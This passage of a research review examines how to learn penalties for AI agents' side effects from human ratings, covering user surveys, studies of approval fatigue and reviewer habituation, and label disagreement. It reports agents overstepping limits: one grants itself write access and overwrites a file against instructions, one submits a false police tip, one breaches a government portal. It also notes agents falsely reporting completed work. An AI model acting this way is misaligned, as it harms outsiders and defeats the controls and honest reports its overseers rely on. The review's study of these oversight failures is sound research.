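Each participant evaluated five categories. For each one, they read a definition and a scenario of about 150 words based on real posts, and reported whether they had experienced that kind of failure. They then rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks afterward. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category.

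Participants rated security circumvention (4.24) and exposure of information (4.14) as significantly more serious than the other categories. They rated premature termination (2.35), over-escalation (1.93) and tooling misrepresentation (1.83) as significantly less serious. Security circumvention also made people reluctant to delegate again, with an average likelihood of 2.14.

These ratings suggest that a penalty on damage would miss much of what worries users. In one of the security scenarios, a coding agent could write only to a single directory. It proposed a change to a logging setting elsewhere, and the user told it to suggest the edit without making it. The agent gave itself write access and overwrote the file. A penalty on data damage would be trivial here, because only one setting changed, and it would not cover the agent's defeat of the control that was supposed to limit what it could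 do next.

In the information scenario, a user asked an AI tool to extract the text of a scanned contract, and the result included a stranger's name, address and phone number. The penalty would be zero because no file was lost or changed, yet participants placed this category among the worst.

A damage penalty would work better in other cases. In one scenario, the agent departs from an agreed plan and wipes an entire live database, which would incur a large penalty. The penalty would also rightly exclude most task failures, because the task reward already covers them. Its main gaps are in privacy, wasted resources, unnecessary interruptions and access given to other agents.

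An agent that asks for permission will sometimes ask needlessly, which is over-escalation. Participants gave this failure a low severity rating, which is some support for asking more often. But they rated the type of failure, not a number of interruptions, so their ratings can't determine how many needless questions would be as bad as one bypassed security control. A designer would have to know that to set u in the earlier formula.

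Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (correlation −0.61 across the 23 categories). Failures they considered both serious and hard to notice included security circumvention, under-escalation, unsanctioned delegation and false reports of completed work. If participants are right, users will give the least feedback on some of the failures they mind most, which adds to the problem of missed effects described earlier.

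### What users do about a failure

Participants also described how they had responded, or would respond, to each failure. Among those who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the remedies they described. They tended to restrict the agent's permissions after failures of autonomy, such as working outside the task, and to check its work by hand after false reports or deceptive shortcuts.

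A learned penalty could miss all these responses. Someone who restricts an agent's access to a folder has expressed a strong opinion about a side effect, but a system that collected only ratings would have no record of it.

Severity ratings can also understate the trouble a failure causes. One participant discarded all of an agent's changes, redid the fix by hand, and began reviewing every change before accepting it, but rated the failure only "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again. An experienced programmer may see an hour of repairs as routine, while someone who could not undo the changes might call the same failure a disaster.

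### The limits of small and experienced samples

Few people rated each category, so the figures for how many had experienced each failure are very uncertain. Only one of 14 participants had experienced an exposure of information. If the participants were a random sample of users, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 1% to 31%. This counts only exposures that people noticed. By contrast, 15 of 17 participants had experienced agreement bias, which is visible in an agent's replies.

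How often a failure appeared in the Reddit posts had almost no relationship with how many participants had experienced it (a correlation of 0.03), so the frequency of online complaints is a poor guide to how common a failure is. Participants' recall was also incomplete. When asked to recall a failure before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific delegation failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories.

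Severity ratings are also hard to compare because people who had experienced a failure rated their most recent example, while everyone else rated an imagined one. Imagined failures were rated as more severe, by 0.60 points among people who thought the failure plausible and 0.84 among those who did not. Thirteen of the 14 people who rated information exposure were imagining it, compared with a little under half of the raters in the other categories. If the difference between real and imagined failures is the same in every category, it explains about 0.3 of the 1.06 points by which information exposure exceeded the rest, leaving a gap of about 0.8 points.

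The sample also consists of people who kept using agents. Anyone who lost a database and gave up on agents would probably not have qualified, so the ratings may overstate how forgiving users in general are. The study cannot show how novices would rate these failures. The Virginia Tech students were new to delegation, but they answered different questions about different tasks, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of experience.

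### When the harm reaches outsiders

Both studies questioned only the people who delegated the work, not others affected by it, such as a professor who gets an unreviewed email or a stranger whose address appears in someone else's document. Two incidents in 2026 suggest that such people may judge agents' behavior differently.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its assignment was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. In the tip, the model claimed to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had prohibited purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

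Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of incident, including cases where Claude submitted sensitive forms it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found "had minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier. This judgment applied to the cases as a group.

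In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police stressed that unsolved cases like the one in the tip involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers". ABC News reported that they also called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic discovered the tip after 72 days and informed the police nine days later.

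Anthropic and the police do not seem to disagree about the damage. The police confirmed that the tip was in their spam records and had never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic emphasized how little effect the tip had, while the police objected to the kind of act it was and to how long they went without knowing about it. A penalty based on damage would be close to zero, and no penalty on the model's actions could account for the company's delay in telling the police.

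The other incident took place in Australia in June 2026. An OpenAI agent hacked a government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance program, and accessed public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Anthony Albanese, then prime minister, said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

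Albanese still called the breach "unacceptable" and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). He also said the company had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, IT Pro, 2026).

In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of model behavior that it called "unexpected or concerning", according to Fortune. That description is too general to show how much harm OpenAI thought the agent did in Australia, so the contrast between operator and outsider is clearer in the Philadelphia case.

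These statements are reactions to particular events, not survey data, and the institutions that made them had reasons to present the events in a certain way. A company may want to reassure its customers, while police departments and prime ministers have to show the public that they take intrusions seriously. The statements cannot show what share of police officers or Australians would have tolerated either incident, and news outlets are less likely to report on outsiders who delete a message without complaint.

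The incidents do expose a weakness in the formula that penalizes acting without approval. There, g depends on the user's approval, which doesn't show whether outsiders affected by the action would object. If Anthropic's instructions amounted to permission to submit forms, g would be 1 for the false tip and the penalty would disappear, even though the police had approved nothing.

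## How tolerance changes when side effects recur

Suppose a cleaning robot wets the same wall every week, and its owner labels the effect "mild" the first time. By the tenth week, the owner may have lost patience and label it "severe", or may have got used to the damp and label it "harmless". Or the owner may have stopped checking the wall and just press "acceptable" out of habit. That would look like growing tolerance, even though the owner dislikes a wet wall as much as ever.

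A single rating can't show which of these will happen. About a third of the household respondents in the 2021 survey said their trust might fall if the side effects continued, but they were predicting their reactions to an imaginary robot. A direct test would repeat one side effect for weeks and ask the same people to rate it each time. The closest evidence comes from experiments on how people react to an agent's errors and from records of people approving many actions by software agents.

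### Early and late errors

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested whether the timing of an error affects trust. They asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each person watched an AI system classify 14 images. For most participants, the system's only mistake was to flag a harmless image as dangerous. The mistake was either severe or minor, as judged by a separate group of 117 people, and came first, last or at a random point. The remaining participants saw no mistakes. Everyone then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

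Trust averaged 3.03 in the high-severity conditions and 3.27 in the low-severity conditions. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. In the military setting, people who saw a severe mistake at the end gave ratings about 0.85 points lower than people who saw no mistakes. In the social media setting, the gap was 0.55 points and not significant. With only about 23 people in each of the 16 conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Excluding participants who saw no mistakes also weakened the evidence that timing matters more for severe mistakes (p = 0.08).

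People who saw a mistake on the first image then saw 13 correct answers before giving their rating, and some said they changed their minds along the way. Those who saw it on the last image gave their rating immediately afterward. Similarly, an owner might label a side effect, such as a dirtied rug, more harshly if the robot asked for feedback right away than if it asked at the end of the week.

But a misclassification is an error at the task itself, so later correct answers are evidence that the system is competent. A robot that dirties a rug while delivering a box has usually still completed its task, and nine more deliveries would not show that it had become more careful with rugs. The experiment also included at most one error per person, so it can't show how people react to repeated errors. Earlier studies of robots had conflicting results about when errors reduce trust the most, even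 within a single session. Freel and colleagues cite one in which failures at the end of a task reduced trust the most, and another in which severe errors reduced it more at the beginning.

### Algorithm aversion

Older research suggests that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. In the five studies reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether a statistical algorithm's or a human's future predictions would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the algorithm make predictions had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even when they had seen it beat the human.

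If people react to side effects the same way, their tolerance could drop sharply the first time a robot wets a wall. However, Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had an alternative forecaster and only accuracy to consider, whereas someone with a cleaning robot may have no alternative except cleaning by hand. People also don't always abandon a machine that fails. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which participants kept relying on an automated engine monitor after it failed in a simulated catastrophe.

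*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2016) tested a way to reduce algorithm aversion. In three studies, participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could use either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when the researchers severely restricted the changes. As a result, they forecast more accurately.

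This suggests that an owner who could adjust a robot's slack, even slightly, might keep using it despite side effects that would otherwise have put them off. This is only a guess, because nobody in these studies was judging side effects. If it is right, an owner might keep the robot because they like having a say in how it works, while still wanting the wall to stay dry.

### What an agent can do to be forgiven

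Designers have also tried to make people more forgiving by changing how an agent behaves. In *Improving of Robotic Virtual Agent's errors that are accepted by reaction*, Tsumura and Yamada (2023) had 197 people enter their weekly schedule with an animated agent's help. The agent then displayed the schedule with three mistakes, such as swapped times for waking and going to sleep. For about half of the participants, the agent gestured and commented as they entered their plans, and for the others it stood still. About half of each group had chosen the agent's color, and the rest were given a gray one.

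Before and after the task, participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they could forgive the agent for a mistake. Their willingness fell slightly after they experienced one (p = 0.0013). In the two groups with an expressive agent, for example, the average fell from 2.66 to 2.56 and from 2.84 to 2.76. People asked about a hypothetical mistake may therefore overstate their tolerance.

Tsumura and Yamada report that the agent's reactions made people more forgiving only if they had not chosen its color. Among people with a gray agent, forgiveness after the task averaged 2.76 if the agent had reacted and 2.27 if it had stood still. Among those who had chosen a color, the reactions made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people may have felt more discouraged by the agent's failure when they had chosen its color and it also reacted.

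A simpler explanation may be that the groups differed from the start. The result combines ratings from before and after the task, and participants gave the first rating before they had seen a reaction or chosen a color. A better test is whether the agent's reactions changed how far forgiveness fell, and that result was not significant (p = 0.09), whether or not people had chosen the color. The agent was also reacting to the participants' plans, not to its own mistakes, so the experiment provides little evidence about apologies.

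Freel and colleagues cite a study by Correia and colleagues in which attempts to restore trust, including explanations, were largely ineffective when a social robot's mistake had serious consequences. They also cite research suggesting that trust repair works best after moderate, recoverable errors, when people can see the system improve. A robot that apologizes every week and then wets the wall again shows no improvement, so its apologies may become less effective each time.

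### Approving many actions

Coding agents provide better evidence on repetition because many ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, so one user may answer dozens of similar requests in an afternoon. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used its coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

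Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with its own automated reviewer, so it had a reason to highlight human failures. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. Each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the early and late figures describe different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly all along. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses, even if it caused the whole decline, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start.

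Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of requests in ordinary use. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading them. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they still think carefully when there is more to evaluate.

A second experiment casts doubt on whether fewer requests would solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Some participants were asked to approve each action, some had a model decide which actions to show them, and others wrote rules in advance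 for which types of action the agent could take freely, had to ask about or could never take.

| How permission worked | Participants | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| A model chooses what to show | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| The user writes rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

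People who faced all 18 requests approved the fewest unrequested actions, which suggests that the number of requests was not the main cause of careless approval. Part of the gap arises because the strictest rule-writers had banned some actions and never saw requests for them. The last column includes those bans, and the gap is still about 20 percentage points. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. The study took about 11 minutes, so it is weak evidence about what happens after weeks of requests.

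### Seven months of code review

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by humans in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

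Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents had improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of their work and comment on it less. However, a general improvement should have made approval rise with the calendar date, which hardly predicted approval, while a reviewer's own experience did predict it. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent. There was no sign that people responded faster. The median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, though much of that was probably waiting time.

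A second analysis of the same reviews weakens the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined the wording of about 10,000 comments and found no steady decline in their variety, technical detail or usefulness, which might be expected to fall if reviewers were losing interest. But people who approve a change without reading it usually leave no comment, so this method would miss the most careless reviews.

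Averages also hide differences between reviewers. In *Habituation at the Gate*, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest did not change. Applying the same correction for fatigue to everyone would make many reviewers' labels worse.

### Who stops looking, and at what

Users' accounts suggest that they become less attentive mainly to routine requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people may not notice or admit it. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and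 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Users may therefore still think about whether to let an agent delete a folder long after they have begun to approve requests to read one automatically.

Some users stop answering approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 80 of 290 problem reports partly to users who had switched on automatic approval, in many cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. A log of such a session would show every action as approved, although the user had not judged any of them.

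People who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be watching it. New users of Anthropic's coding agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, summarizing the same research, adds that this rises to over 40% with experience, but that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. For these users, an interruption is a much better sign of what they object to than the absence of a refusal.

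### Interpreting a label from the tenth week

Suppose the owner in the earlier rug example objects to 60% of dirty rugs in the first week, and this share falls steadily to 30% by the tenth. With each objection again counting as 5, the penalty drops from 3 to 1.5, which is below the threshold of 2 above which the robot takes the detour. If the robot averages all ten weeks equally, the penalty is 2.25 and it still takes the detour, but if it uses only the latest week, it drives over the rug.

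The robot should follow the recent labels if the owner no longer minds the dirt, and the early ones if the owner has stopped looking. The labels alone don't show which is true, so Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that an agent retrained on approvals from tired people could learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries. These would encourage people to approve with even less thought, which would make their approvals worse as training labels, and the next round of training would reward the agent for producing such summaries. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect.

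Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether people still catch them. The same method can separate tolerance of side effects from failure to notice them. Researchers can estimate how often a person objects to the effects they notice by dividing the share of real effects they object to by the share of planted effects they report. The table applies this to the rug, with invented figures for the planted effects.

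| | Week 1 | Week 10, if the owner has stopped looking | Week 10, if the owner no longer minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dirty rugs that draw an objection | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Planted effects that the owner reports | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| Estimated objections among rugs noticed | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| Corrected penalty | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Robot's route | Detour | Detour | Over the rug |

The correction works only if the planted effects are about as easy to notice as the real ones and bad enough that the owner would always report them. It is fairly easy to apply to software, where a test can display a dangerous command without running it, as Anthropic's test did. In a home, the designer would have to cause a real side effect, such as dirtying the owner's rug, to test whether the owner was still checking for them.

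## How consistent people's judgments are

The owner in the last example gave different labels in different weeks. Two people can also disagree about the same wet wall on the same day, one calling it "mild" and the other "severe". How a designer should handle the two labels depends on why they differ. If one person pressed the wrong button, the designer should discard that label. If the two people really feel differently about damp walls, averaging their labels could produce a robot that suits neither of them.

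### Four reasons why labels differ

Labels can differ because someone made an error, people use the scale differently, the case is ambiguous, or people want different things. Each of these causes produces mismatched labels, so researchers need further tests to tell them apart.

| Reason | Example | Test | Result that points to this reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Someone means "mild" but presses "severe" | Ask the same person again later | Their own answers differ |
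| Scale use | Two people find the wall equally annoying, but one calls that a 2 and the other a 3 | Ask both to put several side effects in order | The orders match, though the scores don't |
| Ambiguity | The description doesn't say whether the water leaves a stain | Add the missing fact | The labels move closer together |
| Difference of preference | One person cares about walls and the other doesn't | Run all the tests above | The difference remains |

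Researchers can identify a difference of preference only by ruling out the other explanations, so if they skip one of the tests, they can mistake carelessness or a vague question for a difference in values. The tests also overlap, since someone who finds a case ambiguous may well answer differently the second time. Any of these causes could explain the wide spread of tolerance scores in the 2021 survey.

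### Choosing a repair plan

Li and colleagues found very low agreement when they asked people how an agent should repair damage it had done on a computer. They had a language model write 775 scenarios in which an agent causes harm, along with possible recovery plans. In the first stage, 20 people with programming skills compared two plans for each of two scenarios, explained what they liked and disliked about each plan, and chose one. From these 40 responses, the researchers identified eight qualities that people look for in a plan.

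In the second stage, 230 people judged about five scenarios each, rating both plans on the eight five-point scales and choosing the one they would want in that situation. This produced 1,130 rated pairs of plans, 130 of which two people rated independently.

The table shows how one extra point for a quality changed a plan's odds of being chosen when its other ratings stayed the same. For example, 29% higher odds would raise a plan's chance from 50% to 56%. The last column lists the kinds of scenario in which each quality mattered most.

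| Quality | Meaning | Change in odds per point | Counted most in scenarios about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | How quickly the agent can carry out the plan | +29% | Traffic routing, cloud energy use |
| Focus | Targets the core problem without overreach | +28% | Cloud energy use, online gaming |
| Side harms | Avoids creating new harms | +9% (not significant) | No reliable variation |
| Communication | Informs the people affected | +9% (not significant) | Granting access to systems, mental health support |
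| Autonomy | Respects users' choices | +6% (not significant) | Mental health support, granting access to systems |
| Likelihood of success | Likely to work as intended | −2% (not significant) | AI platforms, public data reporting |
| Long-term resolution | Prevents the same harm from recurring | −8% (not significant) | Granting access to systems, online communities |
| Comprehensiveness | Deals with every part of the problem | −27% | No reliable variation |

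People preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones, and their priorities depended on the situation. Someone can consistently want the fastest plan when an agent has misrouted traffic and want to be consulted when it has upset users of a mental health service. An agent that learned a single weight for speed would be wrong in at least one of these cases.

Side harms, meaning damage done by the repair itself, are the quality closest to negative side effects. The result for them is inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% lower odds to 32% higher odds, so avoiding new harm may matter as much as speed. The wording may also have confused people, because they had to answer whether a plan caused any side harms, but the definition described how well it avoided them. Anyone who used the scale backward would have pulled the estimated effect toward zero.

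For the 130 pairs that two people rated, Cohen's kappa was 0.15. If people chose each plan about half the time, they made the same choice on roughly 75 of the 130 pairs, compared with 65 expected by chance. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is about −0.02 to 0.32, so agreement may have been no better than chance.

Li and colleagues attribute the low agreement to "genuine normative diversity", meaning that people have different values. But their design made disagreement likely, because they told the language model to write scenarios with no single clear best fix and told participants there was no correct answer. They also did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so they cannot show how much of the disagreement was error.

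The researchers collected data that could help explain why people chose different plans. If two people both rated plan A as faster but only one chose it, they probably had different priorities. If they disagreed about which plan was faster, the cause is more likely to be ambiguity, error or differences in how they used the rating scale. Comparing the ratings for all eight qualities would show which pattern was more common, but the researchers report only one kappa.

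The figure is also weak evidence of how much people agree on the severity of a side effect, because participants chose a repair plan rather than rating the original harm. Two people could agree that deleting a payroll file is severe but disagree about whether the agent should restore last night's backup immediately or look for a newer copy first.

Labels with such low agreement can still contain some shared information. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the 1,130 judgments and used it to pick the best of ten recovery plans. On 50 new tasks, people preferred the resulting agent to an unaided one an estimated 67% of the time. When a model picked among ten plans using only written descriptions of the eight qualities, the figure was 61%, a difference within the margin of error. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from considering several plans rather than from the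 labels.

### Asking the same person twice

Nobody appears to have published test–retest data on side-effect ratings, which would show how often people contradict their own earlier ratings. The closest evidence concerns a much more serious decision. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of the paper's two studies analyzed data from 52 people and repeated six of the questions twice per session, changing only the order in which the patients and their details appeared.

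Three of the repeated questions were easy, with at least 99% of answers to each favoring the same patient. People departed from their own usual choice on these questions at most 1% of the time. The other three were controversial, with splits ranging from 53–47 to 72–28, and people departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six questions the same way every time.

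People do not seem to change their answers out of haste, since they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1, on one question). They were also more likely to change their answer when the two patients were nearly equal by their own priorities, which the researchers estimated from their other choices (a correlation of 0.43 on the controversial questions). Someone who labels the same puddle "mild" on Monday and "severe" on Thursday may therefore think it is close to the boundary, and a designer who treats one label as a mistake would lose that information.

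Training models on small samples of people's answers can also make people look less consistent than they are. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session. Models of the same person from different days made the same prediction in about 80% of cases. But when the researchers trained models on a simulated person who always followed fixed rules, the models agreed only 89% of the time. More than half of the apparent inconsistency could therefore have come from the modeling.

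The kidney results give a rough idea of how much error might have contributed to the disagreement over repair plans. Let e be the label noise, the share of labels that differ from those the same people would give if they made no mistakes. Let s be the share of people who really prefer the more popular plan in a pair. If s is the same for every pair and the popular plan is equally likely to be A or B, then

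κ = [(1 − 2e)(2s − 1)]²

Several combinations of error and real disagreement give the same kappa:

| Label noise (e) | Split in real preferences | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | Everyone prefers the same plan | 0.15 |
| 13% | 76–24 | 0.15 |
| 0% | 69–31 | 0.15 |
| 13% | Everyone prefers the same plan | 0.55 |

If people chose repair plans as consistently as they answered the controversial kidney questions, error alone would have reduced kappa only to about 0.55. The rest of the disagreement would need another explanation, which would support Li and colleagues' view that people wanted different things. But the kidney questions were short lists of facts, while the repair plans were paragraphs about unfamiliar computer systems, so error could have been much more common. Asking a few dozen participants to judge the same plans again a week later would have given a direct estimate of this error.

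People could answer simpler questions about side effects more consistently than they did in either of these examples. Most owners would presumably label a flooded kitchen "severe" every time. The kidney study suggests that people are inconsistent mainly in close cases. If so, a single rate of label noise for all side effects would be too high for clear cases like floods and too low for close ones like puddles.

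### Scoring the same failure differently

People can be consistent and still give an agent conflicting scores. In a 2025 experiment reported in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot as it played the card game Set. The robot had to find the one correct group of three cards among 12. Cards vary in number, shape, color and fill, and a group is correct if, on each of these features, its three cards are all the same or all different.

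After each attempt, participants scored the robot from 1 to 10. The researchers did not explain how to score wrong answers, and there were two sensible ways to award partial credit. Participants could count how many of the chosen cards belonged to the correct group, or how many of the four features followed the rule.

On one board, the robot's first three scripted attempts contained zero, one and then two of the correct cards, but followed the rule on three, two and then one of the features. Someone who counted cards would see the robot improving, while someone who counted features would see it getting worse. If the first person gave scores of 2, 4 and 6 and the second gave 6, 4 and 2, the average would be 4 every time, so a robot that learned from the average could not tell the attempts apart.

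Participants agreed about success, giving correct answers an average score of 9.87. Failures averaged 4.20, with a standard deviation of 2.36. Most people's scores followed a clear pattern. A simple formula based on correct cards and features explained 84% of the variation in the average participant's scores. Scores depended significantly on only the cards for nine people, only the features for seven, and both for 20. In interviews afterward, participants described methods that matched their scores.

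Converting each person's scores to ranks would not resolve this kind of difference, because people put the failures in different orders. Their scores for success show that they all wanted the robot to find the correct cards, but a researcher who compared only the orders might conclude that they wanted different things. Asking people how they decided on their scores helps avoid this mistake.

Georgiou and colleagues then simulated the effect on learning. They used each participant's formula to score attempts on 10 million smaller boards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. The networks' accuracy on new boards averaged 62.9% but ranged from 3.2% to 100%. Picking three of the eight cards at random would succeed 1.8% of the time, so the worst network learned almost nothing, even though the participant's scoring method was reasonable.

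The difference probably comes from how easily a network can learn each method. Counting features requires only the three chosen cards, but counting correct cards requires knowing the solution, which the network is being trained to find. Because the simulation used tidy formulas and far more scores than any person could provide, it isolates the effect of scoring method but doesn't predict how a robot would learn from a real family. Participants who knew more about machine learning were not significantly better teachers, although only 12 people said they knew a fair amount or more.

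People could easily judge side effects by different methods too. One owner might judge a dirty rug by the size of the mark and another by how hard it is to remove. The first would score a large patch of dust as severe and a small ink stain as mild, and the second would do the opposite. Their scores would conflict even if both just wanted a clean rug.

Asking a narrower question may reduce disagreement. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), participants scored robot demonstrations both for general quality and for progress toward completing the task. For demonstrations that ended in failure, the standard deviation was 28.3 points for quality and 15.6 for progress. The progress question left people less room to decide how much a mistake should count. Similarly, owners would probably agree more about how many minutes a rug took to clean than about how bad the mark was. But the cleaning time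 wouldn't show how much they minded the mark, so the designer would still have to ask.

Another option is to let people design their own scale. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants sorted clips of robot behavior into as many classes as they liked, but at least two, and could skip any clip they were unsure about. This spares people from making distinctions they don't recognize. But a 3 from someone with three classes is not the same as a 3 from someone with six, so a designer can't simply pool the numbers. The skipped clips, if recorded, may show which cases people find ambiguous.

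### Separating ambiguity from disagreement

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) measured ambiguity more directly by asking each person for a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single rating. A wide range suggests that the person is unsure. If two people give narrow ranges that are far apart, each is fairly sure but they disagree.

The ambiguity of an item is the average width of people's ranges. To measure disagreement, the researchers first calculated how far each person agreed with each of the others:

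agreement of Ana with Ben = (share of Ana's range that overlaps Ben's) − (width of Ben's range)

If Ben had placed his range at random on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected overlap would equal the width of his range. Subtracting this expected overlap prevents people from appearing to agree just because they gave wide ranges. With two people, disagreement is the negative of the average of their two agreement scores, so a positive value means that they agree less than expected by chance.

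Suppose Ana and Ben each give a range for how severe a wet wall is. In the first row below, half of Ana's range overlaps Ben's, which is 0.4 wide, so Ana's agreement with Ben is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. A quarter of Ben's range overlaps Ana's, which is 0.2 wide, so Ben's agreement with Ana is 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05. Disagreement is the negative of the average of these two values, or −0.075.

| Ana's range | Ben's range | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
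|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.075 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.23 |

The first two rows have the same ambiguity, but only the second shows real disagreement. In the third, the two people don't disagree, but neither is sure how bad the water on the wall is. Telling them whether it will leave a stain might help, but debating how much clean walls matter probably would not.

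Chen and Zhang tested this idea by asking people to rate the similarity of 50 pairs of words and the toxicity of 50 online comments. For each task, separate groups of 25 people worked with no help, with extra context, or with new guidelines. The context for a word pair was a sentence using each word, and the context for a comment was the comment it replied to. Other participants had written the guidelines after discussing items they disagreed on.

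For the 10% of items that were most ambiguous at first, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% in the word task and 25.7% in the comment task. For the 10% with the most disagreement, guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2%, respectively. Each group contained only five items, chosen for their extreme scores, which tend to become less extreme when measured again. That tendency alone should have made both remedies work about equally well on both problems. But only context significantly reduced ambiguity in the most ambiguous items, and only guidelines significantly reduced disagreement in the most disputed ones.

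The wrong remedy may increase ambiguity or disagreement. Giving context for every item slightly increased average disagreement in both tasks, but neither increase met the researchers' standard for significance. In the word task, guidelines made the most disputed items more ambiguous, perhaps because they gave people more to consider. Choosing a remedy for each item produced lower average ambiguity and disagreement than giving no help, but these differences were not significant.

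Neither task involved side effects, but the method would suit them well. A designer could ask owners for the lowest and highest severity they would consider reasonable for each effect. Wide ranges would indicate that the description needs more detail, and narrow ranges that differ between owners would suggest that the robot needs separate settings for them. The method does not detect errors, since someone who misread the description could confidently give a narrow but wrong range.

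### What a rubric removes

People usually agree much more when researchers give them a rubric, a set of written rules for choosing labels. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate phones. At a risky moment, such as a payment screen, an agent could take the safe action, take the unsafe action, or fail to do anything useful. Two professionals who worked on internet products labeled a sample of the agents' responses without knowing which model had produced each one or how the other person had labeled it.

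In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 243 responses by software agents. The labels recorded whether an action was safe, what type of action it was (such as refusing or asking for confirmation), and how far the agent recognized the risk in its written reasoning. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but works for any number of raters.

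| Study | What people judged | Items | Matching labels | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
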